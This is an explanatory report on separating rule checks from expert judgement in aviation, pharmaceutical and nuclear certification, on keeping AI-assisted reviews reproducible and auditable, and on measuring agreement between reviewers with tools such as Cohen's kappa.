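# Reproducibility and auditability of AI-assisted judgement in certified safety-critical systems

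## Certification, rule checks and expert judgement

Safety certification is the formal approval that a company needs from a public authority before anyone may fly an aircraft, sell a medicine or run a nuclear plant. Some certification questions can be settled by a rule check, which follows a written procedure, such as testing whether a measured value is within a limit. A rule check gives the same answer for the same inputs, whoever or whatever carries it out. Other questions require judgement, in which a qualified person weighs evidence to reach a conclusion because the written criteria do not determine the answer. Engineers and reviewers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help with judgements. Years later, an auditor may want to know who decided, on what evidence, and whether a competent person would reach the same conclusion again.

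Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument. The applicant makes claims about safety and has to justify them with evidence about the product or how it was built. Some industries require the applicant to write the argument out as a "safety case". In others the applicant follows a standard, and the argument stays implicit in the standard's list of required evidence. Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the implicit argument behind the main standard for aircraft software. Its main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests on many levels of narrower conclusions, down to ones such as that every item under version control has an identifier. A clerk could confirm conclusions that narrow with a checklist,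 but nobody can confirm the main one that way.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and its *How it Works* (2026) describes how it divides the work with manufacturers. The FAA first sets the "certification basis", the rules that a particular design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts plans that name the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show that the design complies with each rule. The FAA evaluates the plans, inspects prototypes, oversees flight tests and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Rushby notes that engineers employed by the companies but approved by the FAA do much of the software oversight.

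Why does so much rest on paper? Because testing alone could never settle the matter. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and Rushby shows where the usual figure comes from. Take 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years: together they fly about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, so 100 in all. If none is to occur in the life of the fleet, each needs a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. No test programme runs for a billion hours. So the approval leans on analyses, reviews and test records, and it is only as good as they are. (Even 10⁻⁹ is not a rule check. The official guidance offers it as an aid to engineering judgement.)

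Certification records also have to last. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) still lets developers reuse or modify software that the agency approved under the first edition of DO-178, the airborne software standard published in 1982. Developers who do so must examine the software's service history and open problem reports. To make modifications under the old edition, they must also still have working plans, processes and development tools from the original project. The U.S. Code (2019) requires the FAA to keep the engineering data it holds even for type certificates that have been inactive for three years or more.

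Nuclear plants can have to keep records even longer. Unless another rule sets a period, US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a plant to keep its mandatory records until the regulator terminates its licence. Most American reactors have already operated for more than 40 years, according to a rulemaking document quoted in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Inspectors may therefore need to understand the reasons for engineering decisions made before they were born.

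### Three settings

Regulators approve airborne software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The FAA accepts the current edition of the standard, DO-178C, as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. The standard sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) down to Level E (none), and sets more objectives for the higher levels. In the 1992 edition, Level A had 66 objectives and Level D had 28. One Level A objective, modified condition/decision coverage, is a rule check. Engineers run tests that they wrote from the requirements, and a tool reports whether those tests exercised every condition in every branching decision and showed that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Other conclusions require judgement, such as one that Holloway and Graydon extract, that the software's high-level requirements are a "satisfactory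 refinement" of the system's requirements. A reviewer can't establish this by counting, and has to understand what the system is for and notice what the requirements leave out.

Somebody has to release each batch of medicine before it leaves the factory. In the European Union a named individual, the Qualified Person, certifies it; in the United States the manufacturer's quality unit approves or rejects it. Government inspectors visit later and read the records. A typical rule check is the assay, which measures how much active ingredient the tablets contain. The acceptable range might be 95.0 to 105.0 percent of the amount on the label. The usual American convention is to round the result to as many decimal places as the limit has, so 94.96 passes and 94.94 fails. Expert judgement is needed if, for example, a dryer ran ten degrees too hot for forty minutes but every later test of the batch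 passed. Someone must then judge whether the overheating harmed the batch, because the tests sampled only a few tablets out of perhaps a million, and some kinds of damage appear only after months on a shelf.

Section 50.59 of the federal rules, the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator of a licensed nuclear plant alter it without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so long as the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator decides whether these conditions are met and must record the basis for its decision. One criterion is whether the change brings "more than a minimal increase" in the consequences of an accident, meaning the radiation dose. Under the NRC's inspection manual (2021), the increase may not exceed 10 percent of the gap between the existing calculated dose and the regulatory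 limit, and the new total should stay within a guideline value for that accident. Suppose a fuel-handling accident has a limit of 300 rem to the thyroid and a guideline of 75 rem. A change that raises the dose from 50 to 70 rem passes because the 20 rem increase is below a tenth of the gap, which is 25 rem. A change that raises it from 25 to 65 rem fails because the 40 rem increase is above a tenth of the gap, which is 27.5 rem. A rule check can therefore require permission for the change that leaves the lower dose, and the reviewer isn't free to overlook that result.

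Another of the eight criteria uses almost the same words about the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, and here the operator has to use judgement. According to the NRC manual, licensees typically rely on qualitative engineering judgement or industry precedent. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one generally counts as no more than a minimal increase in that likelihood, provided that the new valve meets the requirements for backup power and quality and that the existing analysis already covers any new way it could fail. Judgement is needed mainly to decide whether those conditions are met.

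Numerical criteria can settle part of such a question, but not all of it. Industry guidance quoted in the NEI's *Use of Risk Insights to support 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2020) treats a calculated rise of more than a factor of two in the likelihood of malfunction as more than minimal, but the operator need not calculate anything. In July 2026 the NRC proposed going further by letting operators rely on risk calculations. A change would have to add less than 5×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the estimated frequency of core damage, among other limits. The operator would also have to show adequate safety margins and "defence in depth" (several layers of protection). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, objects in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that those two findings take "significant qualitative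 judgment" and that the draft guidance gives few criteria for them. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review risk-informed licence amendments. Under the proposal operators would approve such changes themselves, so the committee wants early audits. The NRC's chairman hoped to put a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

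### Five properties of a result

People who ask whether an AI-assisted decision is "reproducible" may have any of several things in mind. Five terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The same inputs and the same configuration give the same output, character for character. |
| Stable | The verdict does not change under differences that should not matter, such as rewording or the order of the evidence. |
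| Reproducible | Another competent party, given the record, reaches the same conclusion or can show where and why theirs departs from it. |
| Attributable | A reader can trace each contribution to a named person, or to an identified tool and version. |
| Auditable | An outsider can examine how someone made the decision from the records alone, without relying on anyone's memory. |

A result can have any one of these properties and lack another. In the valve example, suppose a language model reads the file and concludes that the likelihood of malfunction rises no more than minimally. An engineer runs the model again with the same file and settings and gets identical text, which is an exact repeat. The engineer then moves the supplier's failure data from the back of the file to the front, and the verdict reverses, so the result is not stable. Another model might word its answer differently on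 every run but reach the same verdict whatever the order of the file, which makes its result stable without an exact repeat.

Three years later, the vendor has withdrawn the model and nobody can run it. An engineer at another plant works through the evidence in the record and reaches the same conclusion, so the decision is reproducible even though an exact repeat is impossible. If the record had included the signatory's name and the model version but not the failure data, the decision would be attributable but not auditable. It would be auditable but not attributable if the record had included all the evidence and every step of the reasoning under a login shared by six people, because an outsider could follow how the decision was made but couldn't tell who made it.

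None of the five guarantees that a verdict is correct. For example, a program that answers "no more than minimal" to every question scores perfectly on exact repeat and stability, even when that answer is wrong.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a large neural network trained, mostly on text, to predict what comes next. The user supplies a prompt, which may be anything from a one-line question to several hundred pages of instructions and evidence. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models produce a long stretch of working in this way before the answer.

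The temperature setting controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Temperature is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers, but not the only one.

In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and adds the passages that seem relevant to the prompt before the model answers. The answer then depends on both the search and the model. If the search returns revision 3 of a procedure and misses revision 4, the model will work from the wrong document, even if its reasoning is flawless.

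A model runs as an agent when software carries out the requests in its output and calls it again with the results in the next prompt. These requests might be for a file, a calculation or a search. One review can take hundreds of calls. A small difference in an early call can change which files the agent opens later, so a record of only the first prompt and the final answer omits most of what happened.

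As of late 2026, the strongest models can work through very long technical files and, alone or in large teams of agents, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, but they still make mistakes. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) reviewed possible uses of language models across the engineering of safety-critical systems. They concluded that the benefits are substantial but that, without safeguards, the models are also a significant source of development risk. They worry about engineers who trust the tools too much and those who reject them without good reason.

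A model can be part of a certified product or be used in the work of approving one. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image to help land the aircraft is part of the product, and the applicant has to show that it is safe in flight. A language model that reads the landing system's requirements and reports a gap is used on the ground, and its mistakes reach the aircraft only through a document that somebody accepted. The subject here is models used to review or decide, and the rules for built-in models matter only where they affect that use.

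## Separating rule checks from judgement in a review

Anyone giving part of a review to a language model first needs to know which of the review's questions the written procedure already answers. Regulated industries were separating those questions from the ones that need judgement long before language models existed, and they have put the boundary in several different places.

### Analyses and reviews of aircraft software

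Section 6.3 of DO-178C distinguishes analyses, which give repeatable evidence that something is correct, from reviews, which give a "qualitative assessment", often by a person working through a checklist. *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024), by two certification specialists at the programming-tool company AdaCore, counts 31 objectives that a project can meet by review or analysis. In a conventional project, engineers write the requirements in ordinary English and describe the architecture without formal notation. They use one tool to check the coding rules and another to check that the source code is accurate and consistent. Even with both tools, people have to verify at least 29 of the 31 objectives by review.

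That proportion depends heavily on how the engineers write things down. One objective is that each high-level requirement should be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. A person has to judge whether a requirement in ordinary English meets that objective, but if the requirements are in a formal notation, where every symbol has a fixed meaning, software can check whether any two of them conflict. EARS, a set of sentence patterns for requirements, falls between ordinary English and formal notation. In AdaCore's example, a function must set an output to "active" when an input stays below 20 amperes for more than 10 milliseconds. The requirement is still an English sentence, but two engineers are unlikely to read it differently.

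DO-178C distinguishes between review and analysis as methods, and the same objective can be checked by either. Some analyses also involve judgement. A calculation of a program's longest running time may give the same figure on every run, but an engineer had to decide which conditions count as the worst case.

### Coding guidelines that no tool can always check

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for writing safer C programs, first developed for the car industry and since adopted by developers of critical software elsewhere. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) explains its two kinds of guideline. For a "rule", the source code and details of the compiler contain everything needed to tell whether a program complies. For a "directive", a reviewer may also need the design, the specifications or other documents. The current edition, listed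 in full in AdaCore's *MISRA C*, has a rule against octal constants, which are written in base eight and easily mistaken for decimal. It also has a directive that all code must be traceable to documented requirements, which a reviewer can't confirm from the code alone.

No tool can fully check every rule, because some are "undecidable", meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) counts 175 guidelines in the 2012 edition of MISRA C as amended, of which 158 are rules, and 37 of those rules are undecidable. As a rough guide, a rule is decidable if it depends on things fixed before the program runs, such as names and types, and almost certainly undecidable if it depends on what happens during the run, such as a variable's value or whether execution reaches a certain line.

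Suppose somebody writes a perfect checker that reads any program and its input and reports whether the program will eventually stop. We could then write a second program that reads a program's text, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When the second program is run on its own text, it loops forever if the checker reports that it stops, and stops if the checker reports that it never stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker can't exist.

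Detecting division by zero is the same problem as detecting whether a program stops. Suppose we take any program, make its existing divisions safe, and insert a division by zero just before every exit. The altered program divides by zero exactly when the original would have stopped. A perfect detector of division by zero could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

A tool that checks an undecidable rule needs a third result, "don't know", besides "violation" and "no violation", but many tools don't show it. Some report nothing in doubtful cases and so miss violations, which Bagnara and colleagues regard as disqualifying for safety work. Others report every doubtful case as a violation, so they miss nothing, but engineers may have to sort through many false alarms. A tool can also issue a separate caution for doubtful cases, which at least shows the reviewer where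 to look.

An undecidable rule differs from a judgement in that every program either complies or doesn't, even though no method can always tell which. The rule against recursion, for example, forbids a function to call itself, directly or through other functions. If two experts disagree about whether a program can do this, one of them is mistaken. In a review, the tool's definite answers can count as rule checks, and a person has to weigh the evidence on cases the tool can't settle.

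It is often better to replace an undecidable rule with a stricter one that is easy to check. For example, no check can always decide whether a program reads certain variables before giving them a value. A stricter rule, which requires programmers to give every such variable a value where they declare it, always gives a definite answer. It restricts programmers slightly by forbidding some harmless code, but major compilers can now fill in the values automatically with little or no loss of speed.

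Labels can also be wrong. Bagnara and colleagues argued that two of the rules should probably be directives. To check the first, which concerns language extensions (features that a particular compiler adds to C), someone has to find out whether the compiler's maker documented them. The 2025 edition covers extensions in a directive. The second rule forbids having the same file open for reading and writing on different streams. Links and shortcuts can give one file two names, so the code doesn't show whether different names refer to the same file. AdaCore's list still classes this as a rule.

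A human reviewer can't confirm that a program follows the MISRA C rule against "dead code", meaning operations that run but could be deleted without changing what the program does. To prove that a program has none, the reviewer would have to show, for every combination of operations, that deleting it changes the program's behaviour. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program, so no analysis, test or review can cover them all. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that guidelines like this serve no purpose. The rule remains in the 2025 edition, and a reviewer who signs it off can only mean that nobody noticed any dead code.

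A definite rule violation may still require judgement. MISRA C lets developers break a "required" guideline if they justify and record a formal deviation, but it allows no deviation from a "mandatory" one. When a tool finds that code violates a decidable required rule, a person therefore still has to decide whether the project can accept the violation.

### The three steps of a nuclear plant change

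The previous section described the eight criteria that require a nuclear operator to ask the NRC before changing its plant. Most changes are never assessed against those criteria. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, sets out three steps: applicability, screening and evaluation (NEI, 2000).

In the applicability determination, the operator asks whether section 50.59 governs the activity. It does not if another regulation has more specific criteria for that kind of change. In screening, the operator asks whether the activity affects a design function (roughly, a job that the safety analysis relies on equipment to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The NEI reasons that a change affecting none of these can't meet any of the eight criteria, so the operator can stop there. A change that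 affects any of them goes to evaluation, where the operator works through the criteria and writes down the basis for each answer. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a set of slides by Fox, who heads a company that sells such tools, gives a rough ratio of 100 applicability determinations to ten screenings to one evaluation.

Evaluation, the last and hardest step, contains some of the clearest rule checks. It applies dose limits, and another criterion compares a calculated value with the design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material. Screening comes earlier but still requires judgement, because it depends on how the reviewer interprets the word "affects", and effects can be indirect. Repainting a wall inside the reactor building may look harmless, but flakes of paint could clog the strainers that feed the emergency cooling pumps.

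Deciding whether a rule applies is also less mechanical than it looks. According to Fox, people find it easy, but the company's software needs more than 20 steps to do it. An experienced engineer can find the question easy because they know the plant rather than because the procedure determines the answer.

This matters to an auditor because a wrong answer early on ends the process, so nobody asks the eight questions about a change that was wrongly screened out. The early steps may also be the least documented. While the guidance was in draft, NRC staff observed that operators needed to document screening decisions but not applicability decisions. At the applicability step, some activities move to another process with its own paperwork. For the others, an auditor may find no explanation of why the operator stopped there.

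### Laboratory results that nobody looks at

A hospital laboratory may produce thousands of results a day, and until fairly recently a technologist looked at each one before a doctor saw it. Many laboratories now use "autoverification", in which software releases results that pass a set of written rules and holds the rest for a person to review. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute first published the governing guideline, AUTO10, in 2006.

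*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how one laboratory increased the share of test results it released automatically from 40 percent to 99.5 percent over 13 years. Its software holds a result if, for example, the instrument reported an error, the value is outside the range the instrument can measure, or the value differs too much from the patient's previous result. Some rules catch impossible results, such as more albumin than total protein. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so this result means that something went wrong, for example a bubble in the sample.

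The software in this arrangement either releases a result or passes it to a technologist who can investigate, so it never has to determine that a result is wrong. A doubtful case therefore takes up a technologist's time rather than putting a patient at risk. DO-178C has no equivalent, since an objective is either met or not, but a project could adopt the same arrangement for its own checks.

The 99.5 percent is the share of results that passed the rules, whether or not they were correct. Not all of the remaining 0.5 percent needed an expert. Lithium and some other drug levels were among the tests with the lowest release rates, mainly because staff had to dilute those samples by hand and enter the results themselves. The rules also contain earlier judgements. Someone had to decide how large a change from a patient's last result is suspicious, and the software has applied that judgement to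 every patient since.

### Sorting a review criterion

These four practices suggest a procedure for any criterion in a review.

1. Split the criterion into parts, each a single question with its own answer.
2. For each part, list the inputs and ask whether the written procedure fixes the answer once those inputs are fixed. Imagine two competent people who apply it separately and disagree. If one of them must have made a slip, the part is a rule check. If both could have followed the text faithfully, it is judgement.
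3. Automate the rule checks with ordinary software, and have it send any "don't know" to a person.
4. Write down what the remaining judgement has to decide, what evidence the reviewer should consider and which answers are possible.

When a rule is undecidable, such as the one against recursion, only the cases the tool can settle count as rule checks in the second step.

An aircraft's software file might contain the requirement "The system shall alert the crew promptly when fuel quantity is low." A review of it might be split into rule checks and judgement as follows.

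| Question | What settles it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Does the requirement have a unique identifier in the project's format? | The project's list of identifiers | Rule check |
| Does it have a trace link to a system requirement in the current version of the file? | The requirements database | Rule check |
| Does it contain a word on the project's list of banned vague words? | The list, which includes "promptly" | Rule check |
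| Does it agree with the system requirement it links to? | A reading of both, with knowledge of the aircraft | Judgement |
| Would the alert be adequate for the crew? | Evidence about the fuel system, the flight and how crews respond | Judgement |

The rule checks are narrower than they look. Software can confirm that a trace link leads to an existing requirement, but the link may lead to the wrong one. The word check detects only listed words, so text that passes may still be unclear. For example, it flags "promptly" but may miss "low", which is just as vague, if nobody listed it.

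The split between rule checks and judgement roughly follows DO-178C's own objectives. Holloway and Graydon treat compliance with the system requirements, traceability, and the accuracy and consistency of requirements as separate objectives. They also found that the standard never defines "accurate", so they had to assume that the parties had agreed on a definition elsewhere. A project without an agreed definition has to write one before it can properly classify that last objective as a rule check or a judgement, because otherwise each reviewer will use a different definition.

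This requirement has already failed the word check, so the engineers must rewrite it. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives missing quantitative criteria as a common reason that requirements can't be verified. Suppose the new version reads: "When usable fuel stays below 600 kg for more than 2 seconds, the system shall display the low-fuel caution within 1 second." The 2-second condition keeps fuel sloshing in the tank from triggering the caution. A test can now show whether the software meets the requirement, and that pass-or-fail result is a rule check.

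Whether 600 kg is the right figure for the alert depends on how fast the aircraft burns fuel. Suppose the system requirement is that the crew must get the alert while they still have at least 30 minutes of fuel. An alert at 600 kg meets this requirement if the aircraft burns 1,100 kg an hour, which leaves about 33 minutes, but not if it burns 1,500 kg an hour, which leaves 24. Calculating the time left is a rule check, but someone who knows how the aircraft flies has to decide which burn rate to assume and whether one rate can be used for every phase of flight.

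After this, the project can write the remaining judgement as an instruction: "Decide whether the threshold and delay give the crew enough time to act in every phase of flight. State the burn rate you assumed and why. Name the evidence you used. Answer yes, no, or not enough evidence." This is much easier to answer and audit than "Is the requirement adequate?" Later sections discuss how far a team can turn such a judgement into claims that a checker can verify, and show the stored record for this requirement.

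### How sorting goes wrong

A rule check can depend on an input that someone set by judgement. DO-178C requires independence, meaning checking by someone other than the developer, for 16 of AdaCore's 31 objectives at Level A, seven at Level B and none at Level C or D. Anyone who knows the level can look up the number. But the level comes from a safety assessment, in which engineers judge how badly a failure could affect the aircraft and its crew. If they wrongly choose Level C instead of B, every later lookup will be correct for Level C, but the project will skip seven independent checks. The record of a rule check therefore needs to show where its inputs came from.

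Thresholds cause a similar problem when nobody has justified them. DO-178C expects a project's coding standard to limit the complexity of the code, and the project chooses the number. Suppose a team copies a limit of 10 from its last programme. The tool consistently rejects a function that scores 11 and accepts one that scores 10, but nobody on the team can explain why the limit isn't 8 or 15. Applying the limit is still a rule check, but choosing it requires judgement, which is missing here. The team should record who chose the number, on what grounds, and what would make them change it.

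A review checklist can make opinions look like rule checks. A form might have the same tick box for "Requirement has an identifier" and "Requirement is accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed". Anyone could confirm the first in seconds, but the second combines three opinions, and a tick doesn't record the reasons for any of them. Years later, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer thought about the requirement for an hour or just went down the page ticking boxes. A checklist can avoid this by having reviewers use ticks only for rule checks and write a few sentences for every other item.

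A newer mistake is to paste the whole checklist into a language model's prompt, including the items that a script used to check. The model returns a table of passes and failures, and most of the answers, perhaps all, will be right. But the identifier check no longer gives a fixed answer for fixed inputs, and the table does not show this change. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models of the time could reach 100 percent accuracy on questions about nuclear plant documents, yet gave wrong answers after slight changes to the prompt. Better models will make such errors rarer, but asking a model will still not be a rule check. An easy way to keep the benefit of using a model is to have it write the script, have someone test the script, and then run it.

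### Is it only a matter of degree?

One objection is that no sharp line separates rule checks from judgement. Every rule needs some interpretation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars and less plainly covers roller skates. The identifier check has the same problem, because "FUEL-12a" could be a new identifier or a revision of FUEL-12. Conversely, trained engineers agree on some judgements as reliably as if they were following a rule. The line also moves over time. The hospital laboratory came to release nearly all its results automatically, though what it means for a blood test to be right did not change.

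Rule checks cover the questions that a particular text settles, and judgement covers the rest. The two don't have to be naturally different kinds of question. If the project's format for identifiers allows suffixes, "FUEL-12a" passes. If the format doesn't mention suffixes, whether to accept "FUEL-12a" is a judgement until somebody amends the format. The line between the two moves when a person rewrites a procedure, and an auditor can ask who did so, when and why.

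Agreement among experts does not show that a question has a fixed answer. Suppose 50 engineers agree that a new valve is acceptable and one disagrees. If this were a rule check, the auditor could apply the procedure again and show who made the mistake, but for a judgement the auditor has to read the dissenter's reasons, because the dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. A project that classifies the question as a rule check because 50 engineers agreed has no place to record those reasons.

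The objection is a good reason not to treat all judgements alike. Some leave the reviewer a great deal of room and others hardly any, and it makes sense to spend more effort on the first group. The objection also matters for anyone who wants to keep the current line between rule checks and judgement, because leaving a question to judgement causes problems that a better text can sometimes remove. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) traced the everyday difficulties with section 50.59 to unclear wording that its own staff and the operators read differently.

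However, regulators sometimes leave more to judgement. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, responds to an executive order that calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible. The proposal to let operators use risk calculations fits that aim. But another part would let operators change some of their methods of analysis without NRC review if they have an acceptable programme for testing those methods and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC describes this as relying on "structured processes rather than fixed requirements", and it would give the operators' engineers more to judge.

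When the people classifying parts of a review can't agree whether a part is a rule check or a judgement, they should treat it as a judgement, at least until someone writes a procedure that settles it. This may waste some of an expert's time on a question that a script could have answered, but treating a judgement as a rule check is worse because a decision gets made with nobody's name or reasons attached.

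## Measuring agreement between reviewers, runs and models

Once a project knows which parts of a review need judgement, it can test whether a language model judges them consistently. It first measures the engineers who do the job today, because the model's result means little without that comparison. A model that reverses its verdict on one file in twenty might still be more consistent than the engineers, but a company that has never measured how often they reverse theirs can't tell.

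### How far experts agree

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to anticipate failures. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. The teams had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, compares their results in a table. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 of the roughly 83 different failures, about one in five, appeared on both lists. The teams also disagreed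 on the five most serious failures. Risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement because multiplication magnifies small differences. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 give 27, while 5, 5 and 4 give 100. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores at all, because the scores only rank failures. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The mismatch between the two lists is stronger evidence of disagreement because it doesn't depend on arithmetic.

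Both teams also missed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Shebl and colleagues compared the analyses with 22 incidents involving these drugs that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. But two teams with identical lists could still have left out omitted doses, so agreement between experts can't by itself show that they are right.

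Teams often hide their disagreements by settling on a single score. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, staff scored 34 possible failures individually before they met. For 17 of the 34, the individual scores for severity, probability or detectability differed by more than 5 points on the ten-point scale. The team then discussed these and agreed on final scores, so the final table shows only one number per failure.

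Car makers face a similar task under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers use their judgement to rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often drivers are in a situation where it could do harm) and controllability (how many people could avoid the harm). A table in the standard then converts the three ratings into a level by a fixed rule. The levels run from QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, through A, B and C to D, which is the most demanding.

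In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) split twelve people with experience of such assessments into three groups. Each group rated two events involving a small driverless vehicle, or "pod", which were a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and braking when it shouldn't. In the first round, no two groups gave either event the same level. After some members changed groups, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower.

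The researchers then handed out tables that fixed severity and controllability from quantities such as the pod's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The groups again gave three different levels for each event. In a final round, with the groups reshuffled, all three rated the unintended braking A but still differed about the collision. The agreement on braking was partly luck, because one group had rated its severity higher than the others did and, under the standard's table, could have reached A only by also differing on exposure or controllability.

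The tables were of limited help because they needed inputs, and each group made its own assumptions about the vehicle and the hazard, including the type of collision. The setting probably exaggerated the problem. The groups had 25 minutes a round and limited information, and controllability is awkward to apply to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement under the same standard. Two engineers independently reviewed each of 3,000 cases taken from industrial projects, and they agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings and descriptions. They had first trained on the definitions and on difficult examples, and every case concerned the same malfunction, in which the vehicle drives forward without being told to. They were also reviewing analyses written in earlier workshops. People may be slower to object to an existing answer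 than to reach a different one on their own, so some of the agreement may reflect deference to the earlier analyses.

Reviewers of whole safety cases have a more open-ended task, because they have no list of items to rate. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* how two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. In the case for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, one found 15 faults and the other 18, with only four in common. In the case for a proposal to manage all European airspace, they found ten and eight, with four in common. In the case for a radioactive waste store, one reviewer found three faults, later reduced to two, and the other found none.

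Part of the difference in the first of those cases came from how the reviewers took notes. The argument repeated one doubtful inference. One reviewer marked every instance, while the other stopped after a few. But each reviewer also found two passages of misleading language, and they picked different passages. The arguments they read were short, from two to 22 pages. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), which tested models as reviewers of such arguments, notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

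### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 requirements:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Ana rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Ana and Ben both accept 80 items and both reject 6, so they agree on 86 percent. But both accept most items, so they would often agree even if they never read the requirements. If each accepted 87 percent of the items at random, they would both accept 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7 percent and both reject 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7 percent, giving about 77.4 percent agreement by chance.

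Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually use:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The figure is low because Ana and Ben agreed on only six of the 20 requirements that at least one of them rejected, and such disagreement matters in a safety review. Ben accepted more than half of the requirements Ana rejected, so the 86 percent agreement could mislead a manager into assuming that either reviewer could do the job alone.

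Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose Ana and Ben review a different batch, both accept 43 items, both reject 43 and again split on 14. Agreement is still 86 percent, but chance agreement falls to 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.72, even if their skill hasn't changed. So it makes no sense to compare a model's kappa on one set of cases with people's kappa on another, and a report should always include the full table.

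For ratings on a scale, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60 percent of the time and came within one level 96.7 percent of the time. Linear weights, which give two-thirds credit for a difference of one level on this scale, produced a kappa of 0.58. Quadratic weights, which give eight-ninths credit, produced 0.73 for the same ratings, so anyone who chose the weights afterwards could pick the higher figure. Partial credit can also be too generous, because a difference of one level under ISO 26262 can change which tests a manufacturer should run.

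The reasons for disagreement are often more useful than the agreement figure. The two assessors differed mostly where documents described a safeguard but no file showed that the project enforced it. A better definition could settle many of those cases more easily than extra training for the assessors.

### Building the reference set

To test a model, a team needs a reference set of past cases whose right answers people have settled by a careful process. Wu and colleagues followed a sensible sequence. They trained the reviewers on the definitions, had two of them review each case independently, and sent disagreements to a senior engineer. Finally, they used a rule to check that each combination of ratings led to the right level in the standard's table.

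A disputed case can be used once the senior engineer has decided it, but it is still not clear-cut, so it is better to mark these cases and report them separately. A model that gives the same answer as the overruled engineer may have interpreted the evidence well. A wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model missed something if both engineers agreed on the case at once.

The team should test judgements against observations where possible. The hospital incidents exposed a gap that another panel of experts might have shared. For controllability, researchers can put ordinary drivers in a simulator and observe whether they can control the vehicle. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* describes a study of this kind that compared the ratings of 15 experts with the judgements of 49 untrained people in seven driving scenarios.

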